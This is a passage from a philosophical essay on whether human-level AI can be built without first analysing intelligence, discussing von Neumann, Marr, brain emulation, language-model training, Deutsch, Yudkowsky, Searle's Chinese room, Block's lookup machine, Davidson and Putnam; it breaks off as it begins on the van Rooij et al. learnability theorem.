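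Suppose an alarm should ring when exactly one of two sensors, A and B, is active. One unit with threshold one takes an exciting input from A and an inhibiting input from B, so it fires only when A is active alone. Another unit has the opposite wiring. Both send their pulses to a third unit with threshold one, which rings the alarm. McCulloch and Pitts proved a general version of this. As von Neumann put it, a finite network can realise any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. (Tasks that need unlimited memory, such as multiplying numbers of any length, also require something for the network to write on.)

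Von Neumann thought that McCulloch and Pitts's theorem disposed of a common argument, that no mechanism could perform certain functions of the nervous system, however fully they were described. People who made this argument now had to claim instead that nobody could describe those functions fully. Von Neumann considered the converse of the theorem obvious, since anyone can describe a finite network by listing its units and connections.

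That equivalence implies that nobody can build a network for something that has no description. But people might obtain the network first, in some other way, and derive its description from it afterwards, so the equivalence gives the construction premise less support than it may seem to.

Von Neumann used the recognition of triangles to show why intelligence might have to be built before it is analysed. It is easy to explain how an organism could put any two figures with three straight sides into one class. One can then add triangles with curved sides, gaps in their outlines, or only a patch of shading, but he suspected that the boundaries of the class would stay vague as the list grew. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of seeing that one shape resembles another, and nobody could tell whether a full account of visual resemblance would fill thousands of volumes or millions. He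 thought there might be no account simpler than the wiring of the visual part of the brain.

This claim is about length and does not make vision mysterious. A description in words may be much shorter than the wiring diagram for a simple device, but longer than the diagram for a very complicated one. In that case, an engineer who insisted on having the description first would be doing the harder job.

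In the discussion afterwards, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the phrase "anything that could be put into words". Von Neumann guessed that people could describe the outwardly visible functions of the nervous system in ten or twenty years, and then draw a network to match. But he suspected that this network would be much larger than a brain, and possibly too large to fit into the universe.

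He still thought builders needed theory. The computing machines of 1948 had thousands or tens of thousands of elements, while he put the number of neurons in the human nervous system at around ten billion. He thought people were unlikely to build much more complex machines without a very advanced theory of automata and information, and found it inconceivable that they could approach the complexity of the nervous system without one. One of his reasons was that a single wrong step can ruin a computation of a billion steps. Engineers therefore stopped the machine at the first sign of a fault, whereas an organism keeps working and repairs itself at leisure.

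Engineers have since built machines far more complex than those von Neumann knew. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. Its designers relied on a great deal of theory that barely existed in 1948, including error-correcting codes, so von Neumann was arguably right that they would need theory. But that theory was about computing reliably, and none of it explains how people see that two shapes are alike.

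### Marr's two types of theory

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned a similar idea into a way of judging AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence—A Personal View*, Marr (1977) distinguished the theory of a computation (what a system computes and why) from the algorithm (how the system computes it). The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, has one theory but several algorithms, some of which use lenses instead of a digital computer. Marr said that a problem has a Type 1 theory if it can be separated in this way.

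Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory, in which many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr suggested predicting how a protein folds as an example. Many influences act on a long chain of amino acids as it flaps about. Only a few matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. It is hard to simplify the theory by leaving some influences out, because nearly all of them are crucial at some stage. Marr accepted that some problems fall between the two types.

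Marr thought grammar might be another example. A speaker has to turn a many-sided thought into a single string of words, and a listener has to turn the words back into the thought. The rules of English syntax might be a collection of useful conventions for doing this, in which case an elegant theory of syntax would only approximate the processes involved.

Marr did not favour building a program before analysing the problem. He wrote that people have to know exactly what algorithms are supposed to do before they can devise them, which is a construction premise for Type 1 problems. Failing to find a Type 1 theory for a problem does not prove that none exists, and a large, clumsy program may work while its details hide a simple principle. Since such a program's only merit might be that it works, Marr judged it by its performance, and most AI programs of his day performed badly.

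Protein folding has since become a good illustration of his point. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a network trained on proteins whose shapes biologists had already measured, predicted the final shapes of many others about as accurately as laboratory methods do. DeepMind built it before anyone had found the simple theory that Marr doubted existed. Such a theory may yet be found, and part of Marr's problem remains because AlphaFold 2 does not show the path the chain takes to its final shape.

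### Four routes to a machine nobody has specified

If the simplest description of a capacity is the mechanism that produces it, builders need a way to obtain that mechanism without first describing the capacity. People have proposed four ways to do this.

| Route | What the builders need first | What they can leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | A machine that can learn, and a way to communicate with it | What the educated machine will contain |
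| Evolution | Designs that vary and inherit, a test for choosing among them, and a lot of computing power | How the winning design works |
| Copying a brain | A scan, and knowledge of which physical details matter | What the copied activity accomplishes |
| Training a network on data | An adjustable network, examples, and a measurable objective | The rules that connect the examples to good answers |

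At the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing suggested that programmers write a child's mind and educate it, instead of trying to write an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain, like a new notebook, contained little mechanism and many blank sheets. In his simplest scheme, the teacher sends signals of reward and punishment, and the machine becomes less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment.

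Turing saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. A pupil taught only this way cannot receive more information than the rewards and punishments carry. A child who had to learn a long poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong word, would be hit many times before learning it. The machine would therefore also need to take orders in some language. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the pupil. Someone would still have to build a pupil that can learn, though, and Turing left open whether its designers should keep it simple or build in a complete system of logic.

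**Evolution.** In 1868 Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that on Darwin's theory, to make a perfect and beautiful machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". MacKenzie meant this as ridicule, but Dennett, in *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, thinks it accurately states what Darwin discovered. Dennett also quotes the physicist Roger Penrose, who believes in natural selection but does not see how it could by itself evolve algorithms able to judge, as people consciously do, whether other algorithms are valid. Penrose thinks that human understanding is not algorithmic, so he doubts that natural selection could produce intelligent programs, not that it produced intelligent animals.

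Chalmers built an argument on this route in *The Singularity*:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce human-level AI.
3. So people will produce human-level AI, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

The second step is open to question. Chalmers argues that evolution worked blindly, while people can aim at what they want and should get there faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve must live somewhere it did, even if it evolves on only one planet in a trillion trillion. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence that a second attempt would succeed. Abilities that evolved several times on Earth are better evidence. Crows and octopuses solve some difficult problems, although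 their last common ancestor with people had a very simple nervous system. But neither animal does science, so the last step to human-level intelligence might still have been a fluke.

Von Neumann had already answered the intuition that a maker must be more complicated than what it makes. He described an automaton that reads a set of instructions, builds whatever they describe, copies the instructions and inserts the copy into the new machine. If the instructions describe the automaton itself, it reproduces. Some random changes to the instructions produce a different machine that can still reproduce, so complexity can increase over generations. He added that a natural gene probably contains only general cues, not the full description his automaton needed.

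Chalmers's other argument assumes that the brain is a machine, meaning a system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. If people become able to emulate that machine, and if the emulation would be a human-level AI, then they can have human-level AI without defining intelligence. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) makes the point more briefly, saying it seems natural that a machine must be able to do whatever the brain does. Searle would object that the emulation might only behave like a mind. Landgrebe and Smith's objection is more damaging to this route, because they deny that anyone will ever obtain the equations and measurements an emulation requires.

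The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Biologists mapped the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986. They still cannot derive everything the worm does from the map, because it does not show how strongly each connection acts or how chemicals around the neurons alter them. Maps of larger brains have still been surprisingly useful. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate more than 125,000 very simplified neurons. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and which of them the fly needs to start feeding. It also reproduced a circuit for cleaning the antennae.

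In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a version of this model steering a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The model's output passed through a small number of neurons to movement controllers that engineers had prepared separately, so people supplied some of what a real fly's nervous system would do.

Work on mice is at an earlier stage. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with recordings from about 75,000 neurons. A companion study predicted how neurons respond to new kinds of images, using an artificial network trained on recordings rather than a simulation built from the wiring. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues simulated a whole mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on the Fugaku supercomputer. They assembled its wiring from general data about mice, and the simulation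 reproduces electrical activity but not behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's.

Emulating a brain requires a theory of neurons, though not a theory of intelligence. The builders have to decide whether to include hormones, the shape of each cell, or the slow changes that store memories. The fly model left out all of these and still modelled feeding correctly, but we can't infer from this what a model of human reasoning could leave out.

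**Training a network on data.** Engineers have taken this route furthest. To train a language model, they cut text into short pieces called tokens and have the network assign a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for a passage is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for all the network's connection strengths, xₜ is the token that actually comes next, and p is the probability the network gave it. If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7. If it gave it one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The training program works out how a small change to each connection strength would affect the penalty, changes them all slightly in the helpful direction, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

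The formula contains no terms for grammar, dogs, windows or reasoning. But a network that has to continue "She pressed her nose up against the" will receive a smaller penalty if something in it tracks the fact that Mary was looking through glass. Developers then train the model further, using people's ratings of its answers and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Some theorists claim to have proved that no feasible amount of such training could produce human-level ability. Other researchers study networks after training to find out what they have learned.

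### Deutsch and the demand for an explanation

David Deutsch thinks this approach is hopeless for AGI, though he agrees with Chalmers that a computer could emulate a brain. In the abridged essay that the Oxford Martin School published, he wrote that AGI research had made no progress in sixty years, and that in 2012 nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He blamed researchers' mistaken view of the mind as a device for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, which he compared to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. In his view, people are distinctive because they create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses.

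*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes passages missing from the abridgement, including his argument that nobody can specify this ability the usual way. Suppose someone commissions a program to explain dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies, and specifies the task by listing acceptable explanations. The program's answer will not be new, because the customer had to think of it to write the list. Deutsch concludes that only an algorithm with the right functionality would do, and that this is what the programmers were asked to supply.

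The argument works against a specification that lists the outputs, but a specification can also give a way to check them. A program that checks mathematical proofs can accept a proof that nobody had thought of when the checker was written. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion similarly suggested that a program could do physics by generating hypotheses and comparing them with existing data. Another answered that trying every possible hypothesis would take far too long. That is true, but we can now say what would count as success, and the remaining difficulty is finding good guesses quickly. Deutsch could still object that fitting the data isn't enough, since a bad explanation may fit it too, and that no program can yet tell a good explanation from a bad one.

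Deutsch raised a related objection to evolving an AGI. Selecting the best candidates automatically would require an automatic judge, and a judge able to recognise general intelligence would already have to possess it. Biological evolution had no such judge, as animals only had to survive and breed. Contributors to the discussion suggested that games such as poker, or simulated hunting and social life, might serve as rough substitutes. It is unknown whether they would lead as far as human intelligence, but Deutsch's requirement that the judge have the target ability is too strong.

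Deutsch also denies that anyone gets theories by extrapolating from experience. He had seen thousands of dates beginning with "19", yet was not surprised when they changed to "20". A reader replied that a learner with wide experience would not be surprised either, because it would connect calendars with counting. Another reader sided with Deutsch, arguing that more data does not help when the process that generates it changes. That seems right as a general warning, though people also struggle when the future differs from everything they have learned.

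Deutsch's most hopeful claim is that the missing idea may be short. People have the ability and apes do not, so the information for it must be in the small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. One speaker in a dialogue by Azerbayev (2022) points out that nothing in evolution favoured an algorithm of human intelligence that people could easily understand, and would rather build machines that discover it from data. Another character, Gottfried, replies in a spirit close to Deutsch's that one programmer wrote the Python interpreter, which is about a megabyte, so AI scientists working together should manage the two gigabytes of the human genome. Neither argument from DNA is strong. As a LessWrong contributor observed, if intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three, the difference between the species contains only the fourth. Turing's program for the Manchester computer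 had also shown that a short program can be practically impossible to discover.

### Yudkowsky's parable

In *Artificial Addition* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, uses a parable to argue for understanding intelligence before trying to build it. He imagines people who add by instinct and don't know how they do it. Their calculators store a table of sums for numbers up to one hundred, which experts have typed in by hand, so a calculator reports an error when asked for two hundred plus two hundred. The experts think it will take at least a century to build one that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

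Everyone has a suggestion for how to build a machine that can add. Some want to enter more facts, or have the machine learn sums by looking at apples or reading the Web. Others want to evolve an arithmetician, wait for faster hardware, scan a brain neuron by neuron, or train a neural network that adds in a way its creators never understand. One sceptic predicts that people will probably never know the fundamental nature of arithmetic. The reader knows they are all missing something simple, the rule for adding digits and carrying, which takes only a few lines to write.

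Yudkowsky criticises the sceptic as much as the engineers. He rejects the analysis premise because he thinks people can find the missing insight, and he holds something near the construction premise because he expects every attempt to build AI without that insight to fail. He supports this with an example from AI's history. If a burglar alarm goes off, there has probably been a burglary, but news of a small earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Researchers tried dozens of special logics to capture this pattern of reasoning and kept having to patch them. Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities then gave a general solution.

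### What the making of language models shows

*The world where LLMs are possible*, a LessWrong post from July 2023, praises the parable but concedes that it has aged badly, because developers did train networks on text from the Web and the networks acquired a wide range of abilities. The post attributes the mistake to the comparison with addition. Language and learning from examples are parts of intelligence, and people have written down much of what they know, including how to reason well. Arithmetic includes neither language nor learning from examples, so they are a roundabout way to get a calculator. The comparison would have worked if intelligence had a simple core like the rule for carrying, and the post allows that intelligence may still have one.

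Yudkowsky's defenders say that he was warning against one bad argument, that a network must be intelligent because it resembles a brain, or that he only meant that building without understanding is inefficient. The second defence has some merit, because a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that developers feed to a language model. But *Artificial Addition* also contains the sentence "Until you know your idea will work, it won't", which is a claim that such attempts will fail, not just that they are inefficient. The developers of language models could forecast fairly well how the penalty for wrong predictions would fall as they used more data and larger networks, but not which abilities would come with it.

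They did understand a good deal, including how to pass corrections back through many layers of a network and how to let each word in a passage affect the processing of the others. A defender of the construction premise can fairly call these insights, but they are insights into learning, and engineers use nearly the same methods for photographs and proteins.

Deutsch offers a different defence, that language models are not on the way to AGI at all. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of a talk he gave in Cambridge, reports that he does not consider progress in AI to be progress in AGI. Deutsch (2019) reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge. In September 2025 he discussed the question in public with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate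 Test For True AGI* reports that Altman suggested language models might solve the problem of quantum gravity within a few years. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch thinks nobody can test for AGI the way they test software. He says people recognise one another as general intelligences by telling the story of how each came to choose what mattered to them.

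This view is consistent, and it may be right about what is distinctive in people, but it makes Deutsch's claim that philosophy must come first much harder to test. If no list of achievements counts as evidence of AGI, then a machine built without the right philosophy could discover a theory of quantum gravity without refuting his claim. For anyone who defines human-level AI by what a system can do, the abilities of language models are already evidence that engineers can make a lot of progress without an explanation of intelligence.

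### Whether an objective is a partial analysis

A critic may reply that the developers did analyse intelligence, at least in part, when they chose what to reward. The reply has some merit. To train a model on mathematics, someone has to decide which problems to set and what counts as a correct solution, and people who rate answers apply their own standards. But an objective defines success without explaining how to achieve it. Marr drew a similar distinction in chess, writing that "take the opponent's king" defines the goal of the game but hardly describes the computational problem of playing it.

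The objective for predicting text contains even less. A network trained with the same formula on random letters would be unable to converse about anything. The difference comes from the data, which millions of people wrote while explaining, arguing and telling stories. The text is full of the effects of human intelligence, and training on it is partly a way of copying people's outward behaviour. Language models therefore depended on intelligence already existing, but not on anyone having analysed it.

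If "predict the next token" is enough of an analysis to build from, intelligence is far easier to analyse than the critic assumed, and the analysis premise is doubtful. If it isn't an analysis, developers produced fluent conversation and a good deal of problem-solving without one, so the construction premise is false of those abilities, though it could still be true of others. It is most likely to be true of abilities for which nobody can collect enough examples or write a usable test of success. The ability Deutsch describes, telling a good new explanation from a bad one, may be among them.

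## Whether doing what an intelligent being does is enough to be intelligent

A critic can accept that engineers trained machines to converse without first analysing intelligence, and still deny that the machines are intelligent. On this view, the engineers reproduced the behaviour of an intelligent being but not its intelligence. The critic's view is right if duplicating intelligence requires behaviour with the right kind of cause, and wrong if the same behaviour is enough.

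### Simulating a brain and duplicating its powers

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, receiving slips of paper covered in Chinese characters and using an English rulebook to work out which characters to hand back. The rules are so good that his answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is carrying out the program, so a computer would not understand Chinese merely by running it.

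The computer scientist Robert Wilensky replied that the man is the wrong one to ask. The man and the rules together form another system, which, if asked in Chinese whether it understands Chinese, will answer that of course it does. Computer hardware can't sort a list on its own either, but it can when it runs the right program. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still nothing in him would attach a meaning to the characters. The part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. Neither man's evidence settles the disagreement, because the program would produce the same answer whether or not anything understood Chinese, and Wilensky would also expect Searle himself not to understand it.

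The Chinese room is meant to show that a program can at most simulate a mind. For Searle, understanding is a biological product, like digestion. He held that the brain produces intentionality, the feature of mental states that makes them *about* something, as a belief may be about the weather. Anything else that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, which he called a trivial consequence of the fact that brains cause minds. Something without neurons could meet this requirement if it could produce the same effect. Searle also held that only a machine could think, because he counted the brain as a machine.

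The philosopher John Haugeland tested the distinction with a thought experiment in which someone coats a Chinese speaker's neurons with a film that stops them from firing normally, and a demon who knows only English stimulates each neuron just as its neighbours would have done. Searle agreed that the speaker would still understand Chinese. He wrote that a simulation at a low enough level to reproduce the causes "and not merely describe them" will also reproduce the effects. By this standard, the demon reproduces the causes because it makes the neurons fire, while a computer that calculates which neurons would fire only describes what a brain does.

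It is harder to classify a silicon chip that takes the place of a neuron and passes on the same signals. The chip duplicates the neuron's contribution if the signals are what matters, but not if the chemistry is. Searle admitted that he did not know how the brain produces mental phenomena, and his principle can't settle the case without that knowledge.

Wilensky also pointed out that a simulation keeps some properties of the original and loses others. A researcher who simulates a storm by spraying water from a hose will get wet. Whether a simulated thinker thinks therefore depends on whether understanding is more like photosynthesis or more like a logical operation. Applying Searle's distinction requires at least a partial view of what understanding is, so a critic who uses the distinction against AI can't also insist that nobody has any account of the mind.

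### Recognising a silicon mind

Searle's article allowed that people might one day produce minds using chemical principles quite different from those of human brains. In *Artificial intelligence—the real thing?*, a commentary printed with the article, the neuropsychologist John C. Marshall wrote that this admission "gives the whole game away". He asked how Searle could know that he had built a silicon mind unless he had an abstract account of what it shared with a carbon one.

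Searle was willing to attribute mental states to dogs and apes, partly because their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours and have eyes, a nose and skin. Marshall thought that chimpanzees looking quite like us was a weak basis for such a large conclusion. In 1636 Marin Mersenne, a friend of Descartes, had compared animals with all these features to clocks, whose wheels turn because a weight or spring drives them. Marshall's complaint is a little unfair to Searle, since a similar nervous system is better evidence than a similar nose. But neither similarity would help show that a silicon machine has a mind, since it is made of different stuff.

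Marshall thought that anyone who accepts that a silicon mind is possible must also accept that minds have something abstract in common, which is what AI researchers had assumed. He was not arguing that AI is impossible. A defender of the objection can reply that if nobody can give an abstract account of what minds have in common, nobody could know that a machine had a mind, even if it did.

Searle came closest to answering Marshall's question in his reply to another commentator, Zenon Pylyshyn. He said that it is an empirical question which materials can support a mind, and that surgeons repairing a damaged brain might find out whether silicon can do the job of the original tissue. Elsewhere in his response he told his critics always to take the first-person point of view. He thought people begin to make the mistake of defining minds by behaviour when they ask how they would know what it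 is like for someone else. By this reasoning, the patient would know from her own case whether the silicon worked.

She might have no way of telling anyone else. If the chips send her muscles the signals the old tissue would have sent, she will say "I understand you perfectly" whether or not she does. Searle himself described such a case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where a patient with silicon implants feels her experience fading while her mouth keeps giving the normal replies. A test whose result only the subject can know does not help solve the problem of recognition that Marshall raised.

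Haugeland, in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), explained the goal of AI by comparing two kinds of manufactured gem. A simulated diamond is a fake, made of glass or another material that glitters like diamond. A synthetic diamond is a real diamond that people made. AI researchers who want to duplicate intelligence want the equivalent of the synthetic diamond.

The comparison makes the goal clear, but chemists were in a much better position to recognise success than AI researchers are. Smithson Tennant showed in 1797, by burning diamonds, that they consist of carbon, so researchers at General Electric knew what to check for when they made diamonds in 1954. Nobody has a comparable analysis of intelligence. People can often recognise familiar cases of something they cannot analyse, as jewellers did with natural diamonds for many centuries before Tennant. But they are likely to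 misjudge clever fakes and genuine examples in an unfamiliar form, and an AI system might be either.

### A machine that looks up its answers

One way round the problem is to judge intelligence by behaviour, so that a machine counts as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block formulated this view as well as he could and then tried to refute it. His formulation defines conversational intelligence as the *capacity* to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. The word "capacity" avoids easy counterexamples, because people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still have the capacity. Block also conceded, for the sake of argument, that "sensible" could be defined without presupposing intelligence.

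Block's counterexample is a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up stored replies. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type within an hour and in which the second party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write them all as one person would give them, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine looks for the conversations that begin A, B, C, continuing this way for up to an hour. Yet it has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any good puns.

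The machine would be absurdly large. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27 choices for each character, so the number of strings of 100 characters is

27¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴³.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and 100 characters is one longish sentence. Most of these strings are gibberish, but a list of only the sensible conversations would still be far too long to store. Block considers an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Suppose, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, but on the same assumptions the interrogator's fifty remarks could still go in (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ ways.

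The size doesn't matter to Block's main argument. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and such a claim has to hold for every logically possible machine, not only those someone could build. If a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, people could reject it without having a better one.

This depends on agreeing that the machine isn't intelligent, which Legg and Hutter would not. Block supports his verdict with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this will stop taking the games as evidence that Jones is a genius. So ordinary judgements of intelligence already take account of how a person produces a performance, and Block is still using the ordinary concept when he looks inside his machine. He would still deny that the machine was intelligent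 if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident instead of the programmers' labour, because all it does is search a list.

Block allowed that a machine could be intelligent without working like a person. He imagined Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and enjoy their films, but whose psychology is very different. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claimed only that at least one kind of process is too simple to count as intelligent. He couldn't say much about what "richness" an intelligent process needs, though he suspected that it involves general principles for learning and solving problems. If people built a machine with such principles, its intelligence would be its own, much as a child's is, however hard the parents worked.

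The argument therefore doesn't settle whether a machine small enough to exist could be intelligent. Block says that the point of his machine is to substitute memory for intelligence, but a machine small enough to exist can't do this for long. A language model with a trillion connection strengths, each stored in sixteen bits, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is far too little space for 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. If it responds sensibly through long conversations on unexpected subjects, it must be constructing many of its replies from something more general than stored conversations. That is good evidence of the richer processing that Block's machine lacks, though it doesn't show how closely the processing resembles human thought.

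A defender of the behavioural definition might add that the machine must avoid searching through an exponentially growing number of possibilities. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described avoiding such searches as the task of intelligence. Block replied that anyone who adds this condition has conceded his point, since it concerns what happens inside the machine. He is right, but this isn't a problem for engineers, who can treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence and also check how the machine produces it.

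Block pointed out that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine doesn't have to be perfect to do as well as they do. In a short test, such as a five-minute conversation, a fairly small store of replies combined with tricks like those of the chatbot ELIZA might be enough. The argument from size has little force against such a machine.

Block also had doubts about a machine that calculates the changing states of all a person's neurons and replies as that person would, which it could do without a combinatorial explosion in search. He compared it to a little man in a robot's head who reads only Chinese. The man consults a Chinese manual about your mind, works out that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" when asked for your favourite philosopher, and has the robot make that noise. If this comparison holds, a brain emulation might reason about your thoughts without thinking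 them. But Block called this part of his case incomplete and warned that people's intuitions about such little men are easy to manipulate. This argument is much weaker than the one about the list, because the emulation's processing is at least as complicated as yours.

### Davidson's artificial man

In "The Material Mind", a paper for a 1971 congress in Bucharest, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a duplicate that matches a person both outside and inside. He supposed that scientists know all the physics of the human body and use it to build a man, whom he called Art, out of the same materials as everyone else. Art moves, talks and answers questions like a person, and his makers can explain each of his movements in physical terms. Davidson then asked how much psychology they would have learned.

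Davidson thought they would have learned very little. They could predict the sounds Art will make, but to find out what he believes, they would have to interpret him as they would anyone else, by considering what he says and does and how it fits together. If Art carries an umbrella, he may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or he may believe that it will stay fine and want to return the umbrella to a friend. An interpreter chooses the explanation that makes the best sense of Art as a whole. Davidson argued that physics has no equivalent of this standard. Two people who both expect rain need not share any one physical state, even though each person's expectation depends on their own physical state.

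The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* describes the theory behind this. In this theory, each mental event that has causes or effects is also a physical event, but no strict laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of physical event. A complete physical description of Art therefore contains no analysis of belief or thought. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, called Davidson's paper a classic. He disagreed with many of its detailed arguments but strongly endorsed its last sentence, which denies that psychology can be reduced to the physical sciences in any important sense.

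If Davidson is right, analysis and duplication are each possible without the other. Hutter's AIXI is an analysis that nobody can build, while Art is a thinking being whose builders have no analysis of thought. So the claim that nobody can duplicate what nobody can analyse is false if "analyse" means explaining thought in the terms that the builders use. It could still be true if "analyse" means having a specification, because Davidson gives Art's makers a complete physical one. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could ever obtain such a specification, so they can accept all of Davidson's reasoning and still say that nobody will be able to build Art.

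Davidson later came to think that a being newly made in a laboratory would not have thoughts, however well it answered questions. *Davidson on Turing* (Kuczynski, 2005) sets out the argument with a manufactured double of a man named John. When John talks about Plato, a chain of causes connects his words to Plato. The double makes the same sounds, but it has never interacted with the world, so its word "Plato" refers to nobody. Davidson held that having concepts consists in having such connections, which the double lacks.

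Kuczynski doesn't claim that the double thinks, but he argues that if it doesn't, its lack of a history can't be the reason. A brain kept alive in a vat since its creation could not think about Plato, but it could dream, and it could be as good at mathematics as its twin in an ordinary body. A copy of Einstein's brain in a vat would lack some of Einstein's concepts without being stupid. This seems right about intelligence, and it limits what Davidson's later argument could show about machines. A trained language model also has more of a history than the double. Its use of "Plato" traces back through books to Plato himself, as everyone else's does today. Davidson could still object that the model has never had contact with the ordinary objects that give language its meaning.

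### Robots, and whether a machine has to be conscious

In Davidson's story the makers copy a human body. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, considered machines that share only a psychology with people. He imagined a community of robots that speak English, do experiments and know nothing about their own wiring. When a robot seems to see something red, a component called flip-flop 72 is on, and the robot says "it looks red" without knowing why. After centuries of science the robots discover the flip-flop. Their philosophers then argue about whether seeming to see red is the same thing as having flip-flop 72 on, and some of them make the same kinds of mistakes in reasoning as human philosophers.

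The story shows that a robot could satisfy any psychological theory that is true of people, because such theories describe how mental states relate to each other, to the senses and to behaviour, without specifying what the states are made of. Two robots could even have the same psychology but different wiring. Putnam put "knows" and "sensations" in quotation marks when describing such a robot, because he had not yet settled whether it was conscious. He concluded that people will have to decide whether to call robots conscious, rather than discover whether they are. He preferred to call them conscious, since he thought it as silly to discriminate against a being for its hard body parts as for the colour of its skin.

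If Putnam is right, Marshall's inquirer has nothing left to find out after learning all the facts about the robot's construction and psychology. Searle would reject this, because he regards it as a plain fact that he understands English and not Chinese. His objection is easiest to share in the case of pain, where it seems that the robot either is suffering or isn't, and that no decision about how to use a word could change that. Letting people decide whether to call the robot "intelligent" is less odd, because testers who know everything a machine can do and how it does it may have nothing left to disagree about except whether the word fits.

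Some of these arguments work against human-level AI only if intelligence requires consciousness or something close to it. Searle supported trying to write a program that could answer questions about Chinese stories as people do. He doubted that it could be done but said it would be a great achievement. He objected only to inferring that the program would understand the stories. He also said that he could have used pains, tickles or anxiety as his example instead of understanding. Wilensky suspected that the Chinese room got its force from its connection with states like these. He was fairly comfortable with the idea of a computer knowing something, less comfortable with it believing something, and much less with it feeling love or rage. All of these states can be about things, so what increases from knowing to feeling is how subjective they are.

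A critic who uses the Chinese room to argue that human-level AI is impossible must therefore add the premise that no system can match people's mental abilities without understanding in Searle's sense. Searle gave no argument for that premise, and his example assumes the opposite, since the man in the room answers as well as a native speaker. The critic could instead define human-level AI as requiring understanding. The conclusion would then follow for systems that are intelligent only because of their programs, but it would not show any limit on what those systems can do.

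Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, and he objects that the list-searching machine does no reasoning. His argument doesn't rely on consciousness. Davidson's account of Art likewise concerns beliefs and their interpretation, not feelings. Both arguments therefore apply directly to intelligence, but neither implies that people can't build something intelligent. Investigators can also make some progress on Block's question by looking inside a machine to see whether it is searching a list, whereas they have no comparable way to find out whether it feels anything.

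## Whether mathematics rules out building human-level intelligence

Searle and Block both granted, for the sake of argument, that people could build a machine that behaves like an intelligent person. Other critics argue on mathematical grounds that nobody can. Some of their arguments target training in particular, which seemed to let engineers build a capacity without analysing it first.

### The AI-by-Learning theorem

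In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that no computer could learn to behave like a person from examples in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many records of what people do as she likes from a distribution D. Each record pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*, both written as strings of bits.

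The hypothetical engineer works under much better conditions than any real one. The records contain no errors, and she may use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. The program must fit in her available memory of *K* bits.

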